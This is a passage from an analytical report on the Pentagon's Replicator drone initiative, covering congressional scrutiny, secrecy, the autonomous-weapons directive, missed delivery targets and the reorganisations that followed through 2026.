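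Greenwalt also warned that paying for Replicator from existing funds would distort the services' behaviour. They might nominate complex projects they wanted to develop but that were not ready, or hold back good ones for fear of losing the money to another drone project. Hicks did send some first-tranche nominations back for more development, which fits the first prediction. There is no public evidence of the second, although a service that held a project back would be unlikely to disclose it.

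The other witnesses were Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Clark thought large numbers alone were the wrong answer to China, which would be fighting close to home and could produce targets more cheaply than American forces could hit them. He wanted more work on software and networks so that commanders could combine drones in unexpected ways. The DISG later moved in that direction with its second tranche. Scharre was more enthusiastic about numbers but pointed out that Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month. Replicator would not come close to that scale even if it met its target.

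### Would drones take money from missiles?

Gallagher's biggest worry was that the Pentagon would pay for Replicator by buying fewer long-range missiles. He said that if a defence secretary could push only one crash program, it should be these missiles, which American commanders already knew they needed in the Pacific. Clark agreed that this was a real danger, because officials who need funds quickly can easily take procurement money that the department has not yet committed.

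The witnesses disagreed about such a trade. Clark said giving up a handful of missiles might be worthwhile if it got the drones started, as a hedge against an invasion of Taiwan. Scharre thought the money for drones should not come from missiles and suggested cutting ground forces or short-range combat aircraft instead. Gallagher himself proposed using funds that had expired before the Pentagon spent them, a total he put at $127 billion over a decade.

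Hicks assured Gallagher privately, and then told reporters, that the Pentagon would not take money from long-range strike weapons or critical munitions. She also said that Replicator was "not a lot of money" anyway. After a classified briefing, Gallagher told a reporter that the initiative was "moving in the right direction". The appropriators used the accounts that the Pentagon had offered, which also suggests that they saw nothing in them that they wanted to protect. Because the request was classified, though, the public has only Hicks's word for which programs lost money.

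### Secrecy

At the hearing Gallagher complained that Congress, industry and the public still had no details two months after the announcement. Clark congratulated him on getting the Pentagon to talk at all, since the hearing had prompted a series of briefings. Greenwalt argued that secrecy could slow the production Replicator was supposed to speed up, because a company that does not know which drones the Pentagon wants cannot sensibly invest in making more of them.

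In November Hicks told reporters she wanted to "create dilemmas for China". She promised to be open with Congress in classified sessions but would not commit to naming the chosen systems in public. The secrecy continued after the department asked for money. In DefenseScoop's *Army acquisition chief hopeful that Congress will grant reprogramming request for Replicator*, the Army's head of purchasing says he cannot discuss in detail a request that he hopes Congress will approve.

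Some of the delay in releasing details was the Pentagon's own fault. Officials needed a classification guide setting out what they could disclose, but DIU had never had the authority to classify information, and its staff did not know how to use it. Another office eventually issued the guide in spring 2024. Hicks and Sherman admit that they should have anticipated this. The department also checked the cybersecurity of Replicator's suppliers before naming them, which seems sensible because Chinese hackers would have wanted their designs.

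Hicks and Sherman say DIU officials gave several dozen briefings to members of Congress and their staff. They defend the secrecy partly by pointing to Chinese state television, which covered Replicator within days of the announcement and showed a hologram of Hicks. The coverage is evidence that China was interested, but not that withholding any particular detail helped. The case for hiding the types of drones is much stronger than the case for hiding the total cost, which Hicks published in March 2024 with no obvious harm. She and Sherman now accept that giving the figure earlier might have prevented some criticism.

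Congress may still not have enough information about Replicator. The Congressional Research Service listed this question as a key issue in January 2026 and suggested that lawmakers could require regular reports or ask GAO to review the initiative.

### The policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon also had its own rules for weapons that choose their targets. DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012, and Hicks signed a revised version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

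The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval from senior officials in addition to the usual testing and legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones are also exempt if they attack objects such as incoming missiles, but not people. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

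| Stage | Officials responsible under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approval before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Waiver of the senior review for urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense, who cannot waive the legal review |

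Both chairs of the DISG therefore had a role in these decisions. Grady had to approve any covered weapon at both stages while helping to lead a group trying to field drones by a deadline. Hicks, who had set that deadline, could waive the senior review. The grounds for a waiver also resemble the DISG's purpose under its charter, which was to look for gaps that forces needed to fill quickly. The Under Secretary for Policy also had a link to Replicator, because Horowitz, who had judged it achievable, worked in the policy organisation.

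This overlap meant that the review was not independent of the people promoting Replicator, and it did not need agreement from anyone outside the department. The overlap doesn't show that anyone approved an unsafe weapon. Grady could not approve one alone, and the Pentagon has few officials senior enough for either job.

It is not publicly known whether any Replicator system went through the review. A spokeswoman would not tell Bajak (2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*) whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Hicks and Sherman's history does not mention the directive, and no public record shows Hicks granting a waiver for Replicator.

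Many of the systems probably did not need the review. The operator of a Switchblade 600, the most numerous type, normally chooses the target on a video feed. Ghost-X and the C-100 are mainly reconnaissance drones. Much of Replicator 2 could fall under the exemption for defending bases. The harder cases are the secret strike weapons and the software for coordinating large groups of drones. A software update could let a drone select targets without its operator, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive.

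Clark said at the hearing that the rules would also require complicated command and control systems, and that the Pentagon would have to keep updating the drones' software after fielding them. Experts told Bajak they expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially if militaries used lethal drones in swarms. Pentagon officials insisted that humans would always be in control, but a person supervising hundreds of drones has much less time to judge each attack than one steering a single Switchblade.

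The advocacy group Public Citizen attacked Replicator in November 2024 as a "mad dash for Silicon Valley's AI weapons", Axios reported. That description suits the coordination software better than an existing weapon such as Switchblade. The Congressional Research Service asks more neutrally, in its January 2026 update, whether Replicator would follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and international commitments, and lists the directive among the documents that set them out. The update mentions no revision of the directive in 2025 or 2026. The directive is department policy, not law, so Pentagon leaders can revise it without a vote in Congress.

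## What was delivered, what replaced the group and how its model is judged

The Pentagon had promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems by the end of August 2025. It does not appear to have published a final count, and Haley and colleagues note that the quantities are secret. The public evidence suggests it missed the deadline, probably by a wide margin, although it had thousands more systems on order.

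### How many systems arrived

T. S. Allen, who left DIU in June 2025, gave the most useful figures. He said on the Brookings panel that August that by the time he left, his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" and put "thousands more on contract", which he counted as a win. The Congressional Research Service cites the same panel for its statement that the department had fielded "only hundreds" by summer 2025, but Allen did not say "only", and his count stopped about two months before the deadline.

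Those two months probably weren't enough to meet the target. The first deliveries came in May 2024, so it had taken about 13 months to deliver hundreds of systems. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 and "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, companies would have had to deliver more than 1,000 systems in the last two or three months. That is at least four times their earlier average rate, which would have been a very steep rise even if factories were expanding.

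Haley and colleagues also cite a Defense Daily article, dated exactly two years after Hicks's announcement, in which a DIU official said the department had so far received hundreds of Switchblade 600s. Air Force Times had earlier reported a plan that implied more than 1,250. But the study also repeats DIU's assurance that it was on track as of August 2025. DIU may have been counting orders as well as deliveries.

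Hicks and Sherman maintain that Replicator was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025, but they write that they cannot say whether it met the deadline or, if it did not, why. They mention, as a possible cause, that AeroVironment told investors in March 2025 that high winds and wildfires in southern California had interrupted its manufacturing and supplies. They add that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since then. The size of the orders makes that plausible, but there seems to be no later public count to confirm it.

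Senior officials in the new administration praised the initiative without saying how many systems it had delivered. Pete Hegseth, who became Defense Secretary in January 2025, told the Senate in June that Replicator 1 had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems. His praise carries some weight because he had no political reason to flatter his predecessors, but he was also asking for money to buy thousands more. In December 2025 Admiral Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command answered a question about Replicator with "It's alive" and said that his forces were "exercising to it live". As the main customer, he would know whether the systems had reached him.

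### Test failures and readiness

The Wall Street Journal published a much less favourable account on 26 September 2025. According to DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), the newspaper found that Replicator was well behind schedule and that several of the chosen systems had repeatedly failed in tests. The Defense Post's *Pentagon’s Plan to Field AI-Powered Drones on the Battlefield Hits Snags* adds that some of the Journal's sources blamed the military for pushing systems that were not ready. Both articles summarise the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones.

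People who ran Replicator partly agree. Kumar told the Brookings audience that some of the less proven systems had not achieved everything they needed to in two years. She said the department was "blowing up some boats" in its tests, and that this is what testing is for. She has a point, but a failed test is most useful when engineers have time to fix the fault, and the deadline left them little time to do that.

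Kumar also regrets not thinking about software sooner. When Hicks promised thousands of systems, Kumar says, most people thought of hardware. Allen recalls that his team then spent about six months collecting test and operational data from around the department before developers could make proper use of it. Kumar estimates that coordination becomes much harder beyond about 30 drones, and that the technology for it was not yet ready in August 2025.

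There is even less information on how many units can use what they have received. Allen's best example is an Army brigade commander who visited his office in May 2025. A year earlier, the brigade had no modern drones. Replicator supplied it with Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and the commander found in exercises that they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thinks land forces probably need about ten times what Replicator delivered. The brigade is a single example, chosen by the initiative's former director, but it is more concrete than anything else on the public record.

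Maintenance may limit other units. Haley and colleagues explain that manufacturers' technicians have to visit in person for more complex repairs and for software updates, because security rules and limited bandwidth prevent remote updates. These visits are manageable for a brigade on exercise but would be much harder for thousands of drones spread across Pacific islands and ships.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General announced in *Evaluation of the Replicator Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2024) that it would assess how effectively the services and DIU had selected systems to meet Indo-Pacific Command's needs. It completed the work on 2 September 2025 with *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025). That report is classified, and the office has released no redacted version,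 so the public cannot read findings that could settle much of the argument about range and weather. The Congressional Research Service still described the evaluation as ongoing in January 2026, which is out of date.

### Replicator 2 and the counter-drone task force

Steve Feinberg succeeded Hicks as deputy secretary in 2025 and so took over as head of the DISG. Haley and colleagues wrote about the group that year as if it were still active, but there appears to be no public record of how often he convened it. Doug Beck, DIU's director, resigned in August 2025, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, became acting director.

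Hegseth moved Replicator 2 first. In late August 2025 he created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead the department's work against small drones, and told officials to put Replicator 2's resources into it. DIU's director had led the effort under Austin's plan, but DIU would now only help to apply the funding. The task force reports to the deputy secretary, according to Haley and colleagues, so Feinberg kept direct authority over counter-drone work and would exercise it through a single organisation, without needing a committee of service and command leaders.

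The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin launched the effort. It appears to have bought Fortem Technologies' DroneHunter F700, which the Congressional Research Service includes among the systems reportedly selected for Replicator. The purchase came within Austin's 24 months, which ran from the date Congress approved the money, but a first purchase falls far short of "meaningfully improved" protection for the most important bases.

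### Replicator 1 moves to Special Operations Command

Replicator 1 went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organisation within Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the military's commando forces. The Journal disclosed the move in September 2025. In November the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire Replicator portfolio had passed from DIU to DAWG. The Pentagon presumably meant only Replicator 1, since Hegseth had already given Replicator 2's resources to the task force. Responsible Statecraft says DAWG is supposed to achieve the initiative's goals within two years, which would roughly double the original schedule.

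This change took Replicator 1 away from DIU, which had given Deputy Secretary Hicks weekly updates. Public accounts do not make clear whether Feinberg receives similar updates from DAWG. Major General Marques, a two-star officer, represented DAWG as its director before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in March.

DAWG looks sturdier than the arrangement it replaced. In a May commentary, Defense One (2026) argued that Replicator had sat "precariously" under DIU as a pilot program, while DAWG was gaining "more permanent institutional teeth". It also described a shift of emphasis from hardware to software, which fits Kumar's account of Replicator's early mistakes. The Pentagon's $54.6 billion budget request for DAWG was another sign of commitment.

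### The end of the steering group

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the Department of War memo that abolished the "Defense Innovation Steering Group", the DIWG and the CTO Council with immediate effect. Hicks had chartered the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, and no public document seems to record a change of name. The two are almost certainly the same body, because the initials match and the memo also abolished the DIWG, which existed to support the DISG. Either someone renamed the group after Hicks left or the memo gives the wrong name.

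Hegseth described the existing innovation organisations as "workarounds built to bypass now-obsolete systems" and complained that councils spread accountability too thinly. He made Michael the department's only chief technology officer (CTO), in charge of its whole innovation system. Michael chairs a new CTO Action Group, which helps him make decisions and remove obstacles. He also supervises DIU, although the law gives its director some independent authority.

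The deputy secretary lost the most from this memo. Instead of co-chairing a steering group, Feinberg is to receive a quarterly summary from Michael of progress and any barriers that need his decision. His legal powers have not changed, so he can still intervene, but an under secretary now handles the routine work.

Hegseth partly restored the arrangement of 2021, when Shyu held the under secretary's post that Michael holds now, led the original Innovation Steering Group and had DIU within her office. Austin had made DIU report directly to him in 2023. Michael has some advantages that Shyu lacked. The department has scrapped the requirements process that Hicks had to get around. From fiscal 2028, the executives who manage groups of weapons programs must also set aside money for adding new technology quickly. If these changes work, a deputy will have fewer obstacles to remove.

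### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a much larger change on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead the command, which will have "service-like authorities" to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. In May, Defense One had expected a smaller command under an existing one. Hegseth wants to combine buying with operations, so that troops and engineers can adapt equipment together.

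A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its chief executive is Owen West, who took leave from his job as DIU's director, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the team's plans to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December 2026, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

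West and Strasiser report directly to Hegseth, so the secretary now fills the role Hicks had as Replicator's sponsor. Vincent's two articles do not mention a role for the deputy secretary or explain what will happen to DAWG.

### What the Harvard study found

Haley and colleagues offer the most systematic assessment of how Hicks's model worked. They interviewed officials, congressional staff, company executives and academics, using a standard set of questions but allowing the conversation to move beyond them. To encourage candour, they did not attribute answers to individuals.

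Their sample leans towards people who had a stake in Replicator. Of the 28 interviewees they list, seven were current or former DIU staff. The list also includes Shanaberger and Horowitz, who helped plan the initiative, and executives from AeroVironment and Anduril, which supplied it. Greenwalt, who had predicted that it would fail under ordinary rules, is one of the few sceptics. The three authors say they would have liked to hear from more ordinary service members and from companies that had lost contracts. They finished before the results of the August deadline were known, so their conclusion that Replicator "successfully accelerated" buying is better supported than any judgement about the finished drones.

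They identify four challenges: difficulty moving money between accounts, resistance from the services, maintenance, and a shortage of suitable places to test. Most American test ranges were designed for crewed aircraft and ships, and many need clearance from civil aviation authorities, which makes it difficult to fly large swarms or practise against jamming. The shortage made it harder to check that products met their contracts and put pressure on the schedule. It may also help explain why tests were still revealing problems so late.

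The five enablers are senior leadership, a shortcut around the requirements process, a focus on nearly finished products, flexible contracting and budgeting, and a greater tolerance for risk. Haley and colleagues treat leadership as necessary for the other four. Several interviewees stressed Hicks's personal role in defining the need, finding the money and getting contracts signed. Haley and colleagues conclude that rapid expansion within 18 to 24 months would have been "difficult, if not impossible" without her attention.

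This seems right, though it is hard to prove from a single case. The closest comparison to a Replicator without Hicks's attention is the period after she left, when deliveries apparently fell short. But in those same months, Congress failed to pass a regular budget and AeroVironment had problems.

### Hicks and Sherman's lessons, and outside verdicts

Hicks and Sherman draw five lessons for future reformers: set ambitious but realistic goals, give people reasons to support the change, lead from the top, stay involved after the launch, and communicate well. These lessons overlap with the Harvard study on leadership, but Hicks and Sherman give more weight to persuasion. In their view, officials who supported Replicator early gained credit for its progress, which won over others and helped the initiative keep going after its founders left.

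The deputy secretary and her speechwriter say much less about contracts, testing and maintenance than Haley and colleagues, who cover them at length. That is natural given their jobs, but it matters because most of the reported failures happened in those areas. Their first lesson also depends on how one judges the deadline. The goal was certainly ambitious, but it is harder to call realistic because the Pentagon probably missed it.

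Hicks and Sherman also suggest that Replicator prepared the way for much larger drone purchases, such as the Army's plan to buy at least a million in two to three years. Replicator probably helped, since the services learned to work with new companies. But the daily use of drones in Ukraine would have shown their value even without Replicator.

Independent analysts disagree about the model. Michael O'Hanlon, the defence scholar who chaired the Brookings panel, called Replicator "a very good idea" and was impressed by the cooperation between parts of the Pentagon, Congress and successive administrations. He based this view partly on accounts he had just heard from two people who had run it. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that the apparent delays were "totally predictable". His criticism of the timetable has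 held up, but it is a weaker argument against the steering group itself, because a late program may still have moved faster than it would have under the ordinary system.

### Whether the model can be repeated

An audience member at Brookings asked what would happen if Congress wanted 50 Replicators at once. Kumar replied that "the constraint is still human leadership". Allen agreed that a deputy secretary could not personally direct 50 programs, and added that the department had few managers as capable as those on his team. He thought five or six were possible, because the services had learned to use DIU's style of competition and no longer needed a deputy to push them.

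In Allen's answer, the services can copy the buying methods, as some apparently are, but not the deputy's power to overrule other offices. Hicks had combined the two. Hicks and Sherman warn about this in their own history. They admire Robert Gates's rush to buy mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq, but quote a former manager of that program who wrote that its favourable circumstances, which included constant support from the top, "cannot be replicated on most acquisition programs".

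Haley and colleagues hoped the committee could provide continuity, and wrote that Replicator would last only if the DISG and DIWG, or something similar, continued regardless of who was in charge. They also wanted a standing budget of at least $500 million a year. But because the DISG's authority came from its chairs, a deputy with other priorities could have kept the meetings and let them become a formality. Hegseth instead abolished both bodies four months after the study appeared.

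The DISG never completed a full cycle twice. It helped choose Replicator 2, which went more smoothly than the first launch, but other organisations took over before the buying began. The second choice is modest evidence that a deputy can repeat the selection process while still in office, but it doesn't show whether a different deputy could repeat the rest of the cycle.

The planned command would need less help from a deputy secretary than the DISG did, because it would be a permanent headquarters with its own commander and buying powers. But it would give up the shared ownership that Kumar thought was necessary to change the services. It also needs new legislation, which Congress may not pass by October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, West and Strasiser wrote in their November memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command would then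 depend on Hegseth or his successor much as the DISG depended on Hicks.
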